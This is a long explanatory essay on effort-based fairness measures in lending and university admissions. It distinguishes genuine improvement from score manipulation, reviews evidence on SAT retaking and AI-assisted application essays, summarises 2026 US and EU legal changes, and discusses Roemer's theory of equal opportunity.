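Each plan also requires a higher credit score. Fang and colleagues treat the score as changeable because people can raise it by, for example, repaying existing debts on time. But a credit score is a prediction based on many features, some of which are easier to manipulate than others. The applicant needs only 6 to 15 more points, and the manipulation that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh describe could raise a score by that much. The applicant could therefore meet this part of any plan without becoming more likely to repay.

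**Paying down debt** has the strongest claim to be an improvement. A borrower who pays off $2,250 of card debt at 20 per cent interest saves about $450 a year, which they can use for other payments. The benefit is smaller if they use up their emergency savings to do it. Lenders' records may also overstate the effect, because people who pay off debts have often just received a raise or other money that would have helped them repay anyway. Paying down debt is hardest for people with little left after rent and food.

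**Timing a card payment** can change a credit score without changing how much someone spends or owes over the month. Card companies usually report balances once a month. Suppose someone has a $1,000 limit, spends $800 a month and always pays in full. If the company reports the balance before the payment arrives, the person appears to be using 80 per cent of their credit. Paying $700 before the reporting date cuts this to 10 per cent. The reported balance is therefore manipulable, although paying early may also correct a misleading impression that the person carries debt. Paying early is free, but it requires knowing the reporting date and having the money in time, which someone waiting for a payday may not.

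**Joining another person's card account** as an authorised user can add that account's history to the new user's credit record. The new user usually has no legal duty to pay the bill. If a stranger sells access to an old account with a good record, the buyer's score can rise while their finances stay the same. If a married couple manage a card together, the shared history may contain real information about both of them. US rules require lenders that report such accounts to show both spouses' participation, so the spouse who did not open the account can also build a credit record. People whose relatives have long, clean credit histories can often join an account for free, while others must pay or go without.

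**Opening another account** can raise a credit score by increasing the total amount a person can borrow. Someone who owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit is using 50 per cent of their credit. A second card with a $3,000 limit reduces this to 20 per cent without changing the debt, though the application and the new account may lower the score at first. Access to more credit could help the person get through a bad month, or it could lead them to borrow more than they can repay. The people who most need this option are the least likely to have it, because a card company has to accept them first.

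**Reporting rent** adds a tenant's existing rent payments to their credit file. It does not make the tenant more likely to repay a loan, so by the usual definition it is manipulable. But it can make the score more accurate, especially for someone who has always paid rent on time and has never borrowed. Unlike buying a place on a stranger's account, it adds information about the applicant. It requires a participating landlord or a service that may charge a fee, and not every scoring formula uses rent. It can also hurt tenants if the landlord reports late payments.

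A rise in the score after any of these changes shows only that the scoring formula responded. Measuring their effect on repayment would take a randomised trial, as it would for savings.

### What US lenders cannot use, and what they must explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts which features US lenders can use. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for lawyers from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance and the use of certain consumer rights as prohibited grounds for discrimination. A US lender could not use Chen and colleagues' classifier for the German data as it stands, because its features include gender and whether the applicant is single.

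The rule on age has an exception for statistically sound scoring systems, which may use age as long as it does not count against applicants who are 62 or older. A lender cannot treat income as worth less just because it comes from public assistance, though the lender can consider whether the income is likely to continue.

The law also affects advice about co-borrowers. If an applicant does not qualify alone, a lender can ask for another person to share responsibility for the loan, but it cannot insist on the applicant's spouse. A plan for getting approved can therefore include adding a borrower, but it cannot require that the borrower be the applicant's husband.

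A lender that turns someone down must give the specific, principal reasons, but does not have to explain how to get approved. "Too much debt compared with income" suggests something the applicant could change, but "past late payments" may not. The lender also does not have to distinguish changes that would help the applicant repay from changes that would only raise the score. The woman with five credit cards might learn that she has too many accounts and close two, with no effect on her ability to repay. Fang and colleagues point out that disclosure rules also do not address whether getting approved after a denial is harder for one group than another.

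### Unequal effects under US law in late 2026

A classifier can require more effort from women even if the lender does not use gender. Until recently, such a case might have fallen under the effects test in Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act. A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet as well in a less harmful way. Fang and colleagues present their training method as a way to search for less harmful classifiers. The feature-independent version cut the effort gap by 60 per cent with almost no loss in AUC, which could have been useful evidence that a less harmful option existed.

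The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to NCLC, the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. Lenders still may not use a neutral feature as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. For example, a lender that used applicants' names to exclude an ethnic group would still break the rule. The regulation no longer offers the same protection if a classifier learns that pattern from past data without anyone intending it. The lists of protected traits and the duty to give reasons for a rejection did not change.

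The CFPB had stopped enforcing the effects test before the new rule took effect. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, reports that the agency told Congress in spring 2026 that it was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Courts may still disagree with the agency's reading of the Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in federal court in Washington to overturn the rule. A second group, including the National Urban League, sued in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to an announcement from their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

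Mortgage borrowers have another option in the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and bans discrimination by sex, among other grounds. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people can bring claims about unequal effects under the Act. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims, but that proposal cannot overturn the Court's decision. A woman facing a gap like the one in Fang and colleagues' data could still try to bring a claim. She would have to persuade a court that needing more effort after a rejection is itself a harm, which is a less familiar argument than showing that a lender rejects women more often.

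For credit cards and car loans, state law matters more. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law can cover unequal effects, and in May 2026 Maryland amended its housing law to add protections against policies with discriminatory effects. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the industry wants a federal court to strike down the rule because, in the industry's view, it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race.

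A similar objection could apply to training a classifier to equalise effort. Fang and colleagues' final classifier does not take gender as an input, but training uses gender to calculate the penalty for unequal effort. They recommend that lenders first use effort gaps only to check their models, and train with the penalty only if they have clear legal authority.

### The dates for credit scoring in Europe

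The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties to test and monitor them. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For credit scoring, they now apply from December 2, 2027. Rejected applicants in the EU can already rely on data protection law, which gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic behind significant automated decisions.

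## How are features sorted in university admissions?

Universities have no single outcome to predict, whereas lenders all want to predict repayment. Researchers have used first-year grades, graduation and later careers as the outcome, and a feature that predicts one of these may not predict another. If a better student is someone more likely to do well at university, applicants can improve most parts of an application either by becoming better students or in ways that may only make the application look better.

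| Feature | Change that could make a better student | Change that may only help the application |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average | Learning more | Switching to easier courses |
| Test score | Learning the material | Retaking the test and reporting the best results |
| Courses | Studying a harder subject | Signing up for a prestigious course and learning little |
| Activities | Practising a skill for years | Collecting titles in school clubs |
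| Essay | Learning to write through many drafts | Having a paid coach or an AI system write it |
| Recommendation | Working closely with a teacher | Choosing the teacher who writes the warmest letters |
| Family ties to the university | None | None |
| Race, sex, parents' education | None | None |

### Grades and courses

Students can raise their grades by learning more, but most of their grades are already set by the time they apply. Hu and colleagues contrast last year's grades with test scores, which a student can still raise. A student with a 3.0 average after three years of high school can raise it only to 3.25 with a perfect fourth year. A measure of effort should therefore treat grades already earned as immutable and only future grades as improvable.

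Choosing an easier course can raise a student's grades while reducing what she learns. Suppose she expects a B in calculus and an A in an easier course. If her average covers 24 courses, the easier one leaves it about 0.04 points higher than calculus would, but she arrives at university knowing less mathematics. A university can discourage this by giving credit for harder courses. That helps only students whose schools offer them, so course choice can be improvable at one school and immutable at another.

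### Coaching

A student can get a higher score on the SAT or the ACT, the two main American entrance tests, by learning more algebra or by learning how the test works. Commercial courses teach both, so it is hard to say how much of a coached student's gain comes from learning the subject. The gain seems modest. Derek Briggs reviewed the research in 2009 for an association of admissions counsellors and put the average effect at around 30 points on the combined mathematics and verbal sections of the SAT, which are scored from 400 to 1600. Some companies had advertised gains of 100 points or more.

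Most of this research compares students who chose coaching with students who did not, so its findings depend on how well the researchers adjusted for differences in motivation and family background. A small average effect can still matter to a student just below a cutoff, and only families who can pay for a course have that option.

### Retaking the test

The evidence on retaking is stronger. *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2019) uses data on American students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014, when the SAT had three sections and a maximum score of 2400. It compares students who scored just below a round number, such as 1490, with students who scored 1500. The two groups are otherwise nearly identical, but the lower-scoring group retakes the test slightly more often, so if its final scores are higher, retaking is the likely reason.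 Comparing all students who retook the test with all who didn't would be misleading, because more motivated students are probably more likely to try again.

The difference in retaking was only about one percentage point, but with 12 million students it was enough to estimate the effects.

| Effect of retaking | All students | Lower first scores | Higher first scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score on the second attempt | +46 points | +91 points | +22 points |
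| Best score after all attempts, combining sections | +102 points | +136 points | +84 points |
| Chance of enrolling at a four-year college | +13 percentage points | +33 percentage points | Little change |

The second row is larger mainly because of how colleges count repeat scores. Nearly three-quarters of the four-year colleges that used SAT scores said they considered only a student's best result, and most of those combined the best section scores from different days into a "superscore". Suppose a student gets 500 on each of the three sections the first time, then 540, 460 and 500. Her total is 1500 both times, but her superscore is 1540. After two attempts, the average superscore had risen by 88 points, almost twice as much as the average total. So nearly half of the superscore gain came from choosing the best sections rather than from better performance.

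The other half may come from learning or from familiarity with the test, and the study cannot separate the two. Retaking can also correct an inaccurate score, for example if a student was ill the first time.

Only 54 per cent of students retook the test. Low-income students, from families earning less than $50,000, were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than high-income students. Black, Hispanic and Native American students were 9 points less likely than white students, and Asian American students were 12 points more likely. The fee of roughly $40 to $60 partly explains these gaps, although low-income students could apply to take the test twice for free. The gaps also reflect when students first took the test. Over 40 per cent of Black, Hispanic and Native American students first took it in their last year of school, when few chances remained to repeat it, compared with just over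 20 per cent of white and Asian American students.

Retaking the SAT raised low-income students' chance of enrolling at a four-year college by 30 percentage points. Goodman and colleagues multiply this by the 21-point gap in retaking rates between low- and high-income students. They estimate that equal retaking would raise low-income enrolment by about 6 percentage points, a quarter of the enrolment gap between low- and high-income SAT takers. Among all high school graduates, many of whom never take an entrance test, it could close up to a tenth of the gap. These figures may be too high, because the students who retook after narrowly missing a round number may have been unusually keen to attend college, and because colleges might raise their cutoffs if many more people retook the test.

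Higher enrolment shows that retaking helps students get accepted, but not that it makes them better students. Acceptance can still improve their later outcomes. Retaking led students to attend colleges with graduation rates 6 percentage points higher, and Goodman and colleagues cite other evidence that such a move makes people more likely to finish a degree. In lending, by contrast, someone who manipulates her way into a loan may end up worse off.

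### Do test scores predict success at university?

Test scores are manipulable, but they are still good predictors of academic performance at the most selective American universities. In *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied first-year students at several Ivy-Plus universities (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Among students with similar backgrounds and school grades, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher on a 4.0 scale than those who scored 1200. First-year averages differed by less than 0.1 points between students with perfect school grades and those with a 3.2 school average.

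Many universities stopped requiring tests during the pandemic, but by March 2025, eight of the twelve in this group had announced that they would require them again. Friedman and colleagues found that students who had not submitted a score did about as well as students who had scored 1300. They also cite research suggesting that disadvantaged applicants sometimes withhold scores that would have helped them get in.

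Other studies have found school grades to be better predictors than test scores. The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024) quotes Elaine Allensworth, who co-authored a 2020 University of Chicago study which found that grades predicted graduation more strongly and consistently than ACT scores. That study followed a general population of high school students rather than students already selected by elite universities. Friedman and colleagues cite similar results from the University of California, where one study found grades more predictive and another found that both grades and scores helped.

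Both sides may be right about the students they studied. Almost all students at elite universities had excellent school grades, so small differences between their averages carry little information. Graduation also depends on attending and handing in work over several years, which school grades reflect better than a test taken in one morning. A grade is also more informative to someone who knows the school. When Friedman and colleagues compared students from the same high school, the predicted difference between a 4.0 and a 3.2 average rose from about 0.08 to 0.12, while the predicted difference between SAT scores of 1600 and 1200 fell only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.40.

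### Do richer students have inflated scores?

If preparation inflated richer students' scores, poorer students should do better at university than richer students with the same score, but Friedman and colleagues found that they did not. At an SAT score of 1400, students from low-income families had first-year grade averages about 0.04 lower than others, and students whose parents had not been to university had averages about 0.07 lower.

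However, this test could easily miss the effect of retaking. Among students with higher first scores, retaking added 84 points on the old 2400-point scale, or about 56 on the 1600-point scale. If high-income students were 21 percentage points more likely to retake, that difference alone would make their scores about 12 points higher on average. In Friedman and colleagues' data, 12 points correspond to roughly 0.01 of a grade point, about the size of the standard error in the comparison by income. Poorer students may also have to do paid work during term or have had worse teaching at school. Either could lower their university grades enough to hide some inflation in richer students' scores.

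The two sets of findings are compatible. Retaking a test can raise a person's score without making them much more qualified, but scores still predict well because the differences between applicants are far larger than these gains. A university could reasonably use scores to choose students, but an analyst should not count a retake as effort to become qualified. Counting only the first attempt, or averaging all attempts, would reduce the advantage of people who can repeat the test, though it would also disadvantage someone who was ill the first time.

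Poorer students still score lower on average. Friedman and colleagues attribute this to differences in schools, neighbourhoods and other conditions throughout childhood. An accurate test will reflect the effects of those differences.

### Activities, recommendations and family ties

Playing the violin for ten years may build discipline that helps at university, while founding a club in the last year of school may only add a line to the application. Admissions readers often can't tell these two kinds of activity apart. Activities also take time and money. Julie Park and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Beyond Standardized Tests*, examined about six million applications and found that white, Asian American, wealthier and privately educated students listed more activities and more leadership roles. A student who looks after her younger brother in the afternoons may be just as disciplined but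 have less to list.

A recommendation is harder for an applicant to change directly, because a teacher writes it. The applicant can earn a better one by taking part in lessons and asking for help, which probably also helps her learn. But a teacher with 30 students can describe each in more detail than a teacher with 150, so an equally good student at a crowded school may get a vaguer letter.

Family ties are immutable, since no applicant can choose where her parents studied. The economists Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found that applicants to twelve elite universities had an advantage over others with similar test scores if they came from high-income families. They traced this advantage to preferences for the children of former students, the weight given to non-academic credentials, and the recruitment of athletes. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who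 gets into the best colleges and why?* (2025), these three factors were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with success after college, whereas academic credentials such as test scores strongly predicted it.

Dropping the preference for alumni's children would therefore make these universities little or no worse at predicting careers, though they may value the preference for other reasons, such as donations. The result for non-academic credentials is weaker evidence about any particular activity, because it covers whatever the universities rewarded in their ratings. A skill that has no effect on earnings could also still be worth having on campus.

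The same study compared waitlisted applicants who were admitted with those who were not. It found that attending one of these universities instead of an average flagship public university raised the chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by half and nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school. A university that judges its admissions decisions by its graduates' careers is therefore partly measuring its own effect on those careers.

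### Essays and family income

Replacing tests with essays would not remove the influence of money. *Essay content is strongly related to household income and SAT scores* analysed 240,000 essays that 60,000 applicants submitted to the University of California in 2016, and found that the essays' content correlated more strongly with reported household income than SAT scores did. *Language, culture, and systems of evaluation*, a Stanford dissertation that includes this work, reports that the essays were also very strong predictors of SAT scores.

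Essays carry a lot of information about an applicant's background, and families can pay coaches to improve them. The correlation between essay content and income does not, however, show that admissions staff prefer what richer applicants write. Staff may adjust for an applicant's circumstances, and they sometimes distrust a very polished essay that does not fit the rest of the application.

Rewriting an application essay can be improvement or manipulation. A student who works through five drafts with a teacher may write better at university. If a coach writes the fifth draft, the student gets a similar essay and learns much less.

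### What AI has changed

With AI writing tools, almost everyone can get help that used to require a teacher with spare time or a paid coach. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university between 2020 and 2024. They trained a detector on essays from before ChatGPT and on AI-written essays, then estimated how closely each new essay resembled AI writing. They counted applicants as lower-income if the university had waived their application fee because of financial need.

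| | Lower-income applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated AI share of an essay, 2023–24 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Applicants in the highest-use category, 2023–24 | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Admitted or waitlisted before AI tools were common | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, 2023–24 | 12.3% | 26.3% |

The detector is better for comparing groups than for judging individuals. It attributed about 3 to 5 per cent of the text to AI even before ChatGPT was common, so the true shares in 2023–24 were probably lower than those in the table.

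By 2024 the essays of richer and poorer applicants had become more alike in vocabulary and complexity, but the gap in admissions had grown. Applicants whose essays looked more like AI writing were less likely to be admitted, even after the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores and other credentials. At an estimated AI share of 13 per cent, the odds of admission were about 11 per cent lower for richer applicants and 22 per cent lower for poorer ones. For a poorer applicant with an average chance of admission, this would reduce that chance from 12.3 to about 10 per cent.

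Readers may have judged AI-assisted essays by poorer students more harshly, as Lee and colleagues suspect, but the study did not observe readers' judgments. Students who relied heavily on AI may have had weaker ideas, less time or worse recommendations, none of which the adjustments would capture. Essay length accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the difference in the penalty between the two groups. The wider admissions gap has other possible causes, since 2023–24 was also the first cycle after the Supreme Court restricted the use of race, and the pandemic had disrupted earlier years. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot show that AI caused the gap to widen.

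AI may also push applicants towards a particular writing style. Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns* describes a comparison of more than 150,000 human essays with more than 25,000 written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In that comparison, the AI style was closest to that of privileged men, though newer models may write differently. Sounding like a successful applicant does not make anyone a better student, so this use of AI is manipulation by the causal test.

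Admissions offices have responded to AI writing partly with rules and partly by relying less on style. Since 2023, the Common App, an application form shared by many American universities, has counted it as fraud to submit an AI system's substantive work as one's own. This rule is difficult to enforce because no detector reliably identifies AI writing in a single essay. Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical score in 2024. Its dean of admissions said the university still read them to understand applicants, but no longer assumed that they showed how well an applicant could write. This makes detecting AI less important for judging writing skill, but Duke's readers still have to trust applicants' accounts of events.

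### How a costly signal becomes a cheap one

The clearest evidence of what universities may lose comes from hiring. A piece of writing can reveal ability if good applicants find it easier to produce. Suppose a proposal tailored to a job takes a skilled programmer ten minutes and an unskilled one an hour, and each would spend up to half an hour to improve their chance of being hired. Only the skilled programmer will write one, so employers can infer skill from it. If an AI tool can write the proposal in a minute, both programmers will send one, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

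Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern in applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools were common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less effort tended to be more tailored.

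They then used a model of the earlier market to simulate one in which proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures isolate the loss of the signal from other effects of AI, such as making workers more productive. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also covers freelancers, also found that cover letters became less informative, but found no evidence that overall hiring rates or wages had changed.

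Two other studies of hiring suggest a smaller loss. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4 to 9 per cent. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly to standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

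The damage would probably be smaller at universities than in the Freelancer.com simulation. A Freelancer.com worker's visible record, such as past reviews, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, so employers had little other information about ability. A university also sees grades and usually test scores. The damage would be greater at a university that had dropped tests and relied on essays to choose among applicants with nearly perfect grades.

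The hiring research also suggests that the fairness of a manipulable feature depends partly on who can change it more easily. A feature rewards wealth if rich applicants can change it more easily than poor ones, but it carries useful information if able applicants can change it more easily than others. Essays used to do some of both, and cheap AI help weakens both effects.

### What applicants may write about race

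Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, American universities may no longer treat an applicant's race as a reason to admit or reject her. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, whether through discrimination, inspiration or something else. They must tie any credit they give to the individual applicant, for example to her determination in facing discrimination. They cannot use essays to restore the prohibited racial preferences indirectly.

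Universities cannot consider a checkbox recording an applicant's race, but they can consider an experience involving race that she describes in an essay. She can't change the past experience, but she can change a great deal about the essay. To write it, she has to know that the subject is allowed, be willing to discuss it with strangers and tell the story well. AI tools make it easier to tell both true and invented stories well.

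The federal government is now looking for universities that still consider race directly. In August 2026, the Justice Department accused Duke's law school of doing so, according to ABC News' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). It and the Education Department later said that Berkeley's law school had preferred Black applicants in its 2024 and 2025 admissions, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Berkeley Law Is Racially Biased In Admissions*. Higher Ed Dive's *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026) lists such cases, and George Washington University was added at the end of August. These are the government's accusations, not court rulings.

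The Supreme Court has agreed to consider the separate question of policies that never mention race, in a case about four selective public middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) explains that pupils enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardised tests, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. A group of parents argues that the county designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian American pupils.

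Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented among those admitted, compared with those who applied. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) agreed on October 19 to hear it, but only to decide whether parents in this position must show that the policy disproportionately harmed their group before they can prove intentional discrimination. Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* notes that the Court had turned away two similar cases since 2023. *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions* (Chung, 2026) reports that the Court should rule by the end of June.

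The outcome could affect anyone who wants to equalise effort in admissions. Setting a lower test threshold for pupils at poorer schools can allow for the greater effort they need to reach a given score, and it does not use anyone's race. If the parents win, similar policies will be easier to challenge in court when there is evidence that their designers wanted to change the racial mix. A university would create such evidence if it chose its thresholds by measuring the effort gap between racial groups.

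## Does a change in an improvable feature show how hard a person tried?

Most fairness measures define effort as the difficulty of the changes a person would still have to make. In everyday speech, effort more often means the work someone has already put in. A borrower who has worked hard for years may still be much further below a lender's threshold than one who has hardly tried. Even when a feature does change, the size of the change doesn't reliably show how hard the person worked for it.

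### The same raise for different amounts of work

Suppose two loan applicants each earn $30,000 a year and must earn $40,000 to be accepted. Both work 50 weeks a year, but at different wages.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $40 | $16 |
| Hours a week now | 15 | 37.5 |
| Hours a week needed to earn $40,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Extra hours a week | 5 | 12.5 |

A measure that counts each extra dollar of income as the same amount of effort assigns both applicants the same effort. Using a different rate for each group doesn't help if they belong to the same group. Either measure would also assign a lot of effort to a third applicant who gained the whole $10,000 because her employer raised everyone's pay, and none to a fourth who spent a year of evenings on a course and got no raise.

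An extra $10,000 makes a loan easier to repay no matter how the borrower got it, but the lender can't conclude that someone whose income rose more deserves more recognition for effort.

### Comparing people with others in their position

The economist John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity tries to separate effort from advantage. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) explains a person's outcome by her circumstances, her effort and policy. Circumstances are whatever she can't control, or whatever society doesn't want to hold her responsible for, such as her parents' income. Effort covers the actions society does hold her responsible for. Policy is what the state does, such as how much it spends on each school. People with the same circumstances form a type.

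Opportunities are equal if outcomes depend on effort and not on circumstances. But circumstances also affect effort. If children from poor families leave school earlier on average, no individual child is responsible for that average. Roemer therefore measures how hard a person tried by her rank within her type, the group of people who share her circumstances.

In his example, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. These numbers could be hours of homework a day.

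| Homework a day | Rank in the advantaged type | Rank in the disadvantaged type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 hours | Below everyone | 50th percentile |
| 1.25 hours | 25th percentile | Top |
| 1.5 hours | 50th percentile | Above everyone |

A disadvantaged pupil who does 0.75 hours of homework has tried as hard, in Roemer's sense, as an advantaged pupil who does 1.5. If a pupil's mark is 40 plus 20 for each hour, the first gets 55 and the second gets 70. The same 15-point gap appears at every rank. Under Roemer's theory, this gap is inequality of opportunity, even though an hour of homework earns everyone the same number of marks. The 20-point difference between the least and most hard-working pupils within each type is acceptable under the theory.

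To choose a policy φ, Roemer maximises

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(π, φ) dπ,

where v_t(π, φ) is the outcome for a person at rank π in type t. At each rank, the formula takes the outcome of whichever type does worst, then averages these outcomes over all ranks. In the homework example the disadvantaged type does worse at every rank, so the best policy is the one that most raises its average mark, now 55. Lowering the other type's marks would achieve nothing.

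The theory can lead to drastic policies. In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins describes how Roemer applied it to American school spending and young men's later wages, with types based on parents' education. Under the resulting policy, schools would spend $5,360 on each pupil in the least advantaged type and $1,110 on each pupil in the most advantaged.

Roemer infers effort from outcomes. He assumes that people of the same type who face the same policy do better only if they try harder, so a person's rank by outcome within that type is also her rank by effort. Luck therefore counts as effort, as does any circumstance missing from the data. Roemer acknowledges both problems and recommends recording as many circumstances as possible. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) notes that Swedish records are detailed enough to define more than a thousand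 types, but that few other countries have data nearly as good.

The rank-based effort measure of Heidari and colleagues is based on this idea, but it groups people by a trait such as gender or race, so its groups are much coarser than Roemer's types. If the two loan applicants are both women, they have the same income rank, and the same raise counts as equal effort for both. The measure could distinguish them only if its groups also reflected why one of them earns $16 an hour.

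### Whether the will to try is itself luck

The philosopher John Rawls doubted that anyone could separate effort from good fortune. Arneson (2007), in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, quotes his view that "the better endowed are more likely, other things equal, to strive conscientiously". A child who finds mathematics easy gets more out of practising it, so she practises more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* also notes that a person's level of effort may be inseparable from her talent.

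Arneson reads Rawls as arguing that people may be responsible for some of what they do, but choice and luck are so thoroughly mixed that public institutions can't reliably tell how much. This argument applies well to lending, because a lender knows little about an applicant's life.

Roemer's measure answers part of the objection by comparing people within types. If poverty discourages a whole type from studying, that doesn't lower any member's measured effort. But the measure doesn't correct for influences that differ within a type. If one poor child works harder than another because an aunt encouraged her, the measure counts the extra work as her own effort.

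Philosophers also disagree about which preferences people should answer for. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, consider a man who grows up poor, struggles at an underfunded school and comes to dislike education. G. A. Cohen would not hold him responsible for his resulting low wage. Ronald Dworkin presumably would, provided the man identifies with his dislike and doesn't regard it as a compulsion.

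Another reply is that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has causes. Roemer accepts this view, which philosophers call compatibilism. He holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought, even if science could one day trace those thoughts to circumstances. When a co-author suggested using brain scans as data on circumstances, he objected that every action has a matching brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it.

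Roemer makes an exception for children, treating everything they do below some age of consent, perhaps 16, as a result of their circumstances. In university admissions, most of an applicant's school record would then count as circumstance rather than effort. A 17-year-old would not be held responsible for poor grades she got at 14, although those grades might still predict how well she would do at university.

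Jenkins objects to the comparisons both between and within types. He imagines two students who rank equally low within their types, one at a school in a deprived area and one at a top private school. By Roemer's measure, they tried equally little. But the first may have given up because he sees no jobs nearby, and the second may be relying on family money. Jenkins accepts that better data could in principle allow the measure to count such experiences as circumstances, but he questions whether a person's way of coping with injustice should count as a circumstance at all. He also argues that chance events and personality affect how hard people of the same type work, so a high rank need not reflect a free choice.

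Roemer answers critics who construct such cases by saying that social science only aims to be approximately right. This is a fair defence of using the ranking to set a school budget, where errors about individuals may largely average out. It is much weaker when a lender uses the ranking to judge one applicant, who bears the full effect of any error.

### What common fairness measures assume about effort

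Fairness measures that never mention effort still make assumptions about what people are accountable for. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, bring these out by translating the measures into the language of equal opportunity. They divide features into those for which a person is morally accountable and those for which she is not. Let d be what she should receive on the basis of the first kind, and a what she actually receives. Her advantage from the classifier is

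u = a − d.

In the version they call Rawlsian, people with the same d must have the same chances of each value of u, whatever their race, sex or other circumstances. In the version based on Roemer, people with the same *rank* of d within their group must have the same chances. Different choices of a and d produce familiar measures of fairness.

| Measure | What a person should receive, d | What she receives, a | Version |
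|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | Her true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | The prediction | Her true outcome | Roemer's |

For equalized odds, u is the decision minus the true outcome. Among people who would repay, the true outcome is always 1, so u can have the same distribution in every group only if every group has the same acceptance rate. The same is true among people who would default. Equalized odds requires both conditions, so it assumes that everyone who would repay is equally deserving, no matter what they had to do to get into that position.

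Predictive value parity requires that the people a classifier accepts turn out to be qualified equally often in every group, and likewise for those it rejects. It treats people as accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues compare this to drink-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they take whether or not they crash. Classifiers generally cannot satisfy both predictive value parity and equalized odds, and on this account the conflict is between two views of what people are accountable for.

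The same method can be applied to equal improvability, which came later. Let a be 1 if a rejected person could reach acceptance within the budget and 0 otherwise, and let d be the same for all rejected people. The Rawlsian condition then requires equal improvability. Under this measure, all rejected borrowers count as equally accountable for their position, whether they have worked hard for years or hardly tried.

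Being able to change a feature also doesn't determine whether someone is accountable for it. A borrower may be to blame for a past default that she can no longer undo, but not for a low income that she could still raise. Heidari and colleagues leave it to the people affected and to experts in each field to decide which features people are accountable for.

The two versions of equal opportunity can also lead to different decisions. In one example, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Under the Rawlsian version, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. Under Roemer's version, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their own sex. An employer might object that Ben knows more than Alice. Roemer limits his theory, and thinks surgeons' final exams should depend entirely on merit because patients bear the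 consequences. A similar limit seems sensible in lending, since a borrower who tried hard given her circumstances but can't repay will be worse off with the loan.

### Effort as force

Two people with identical CVs may have needed very different amounts of effort to build them. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to measure this past effort directly. They argue that the cost of recourse is the wrong measure because it changes whenever a lender changes its classifier, while past effort does not. The cost of recourse is also undefined for people the classifier already accepts.

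Their measure follows a philosophical idea that effort is a force applied against resistance. In physics, force equals mass times acceleration. The measure replaces mass with inertia, which means the disadvantages outside a person's control that hold her back, and uses acceleration to describe how a feature such as income changes over time.

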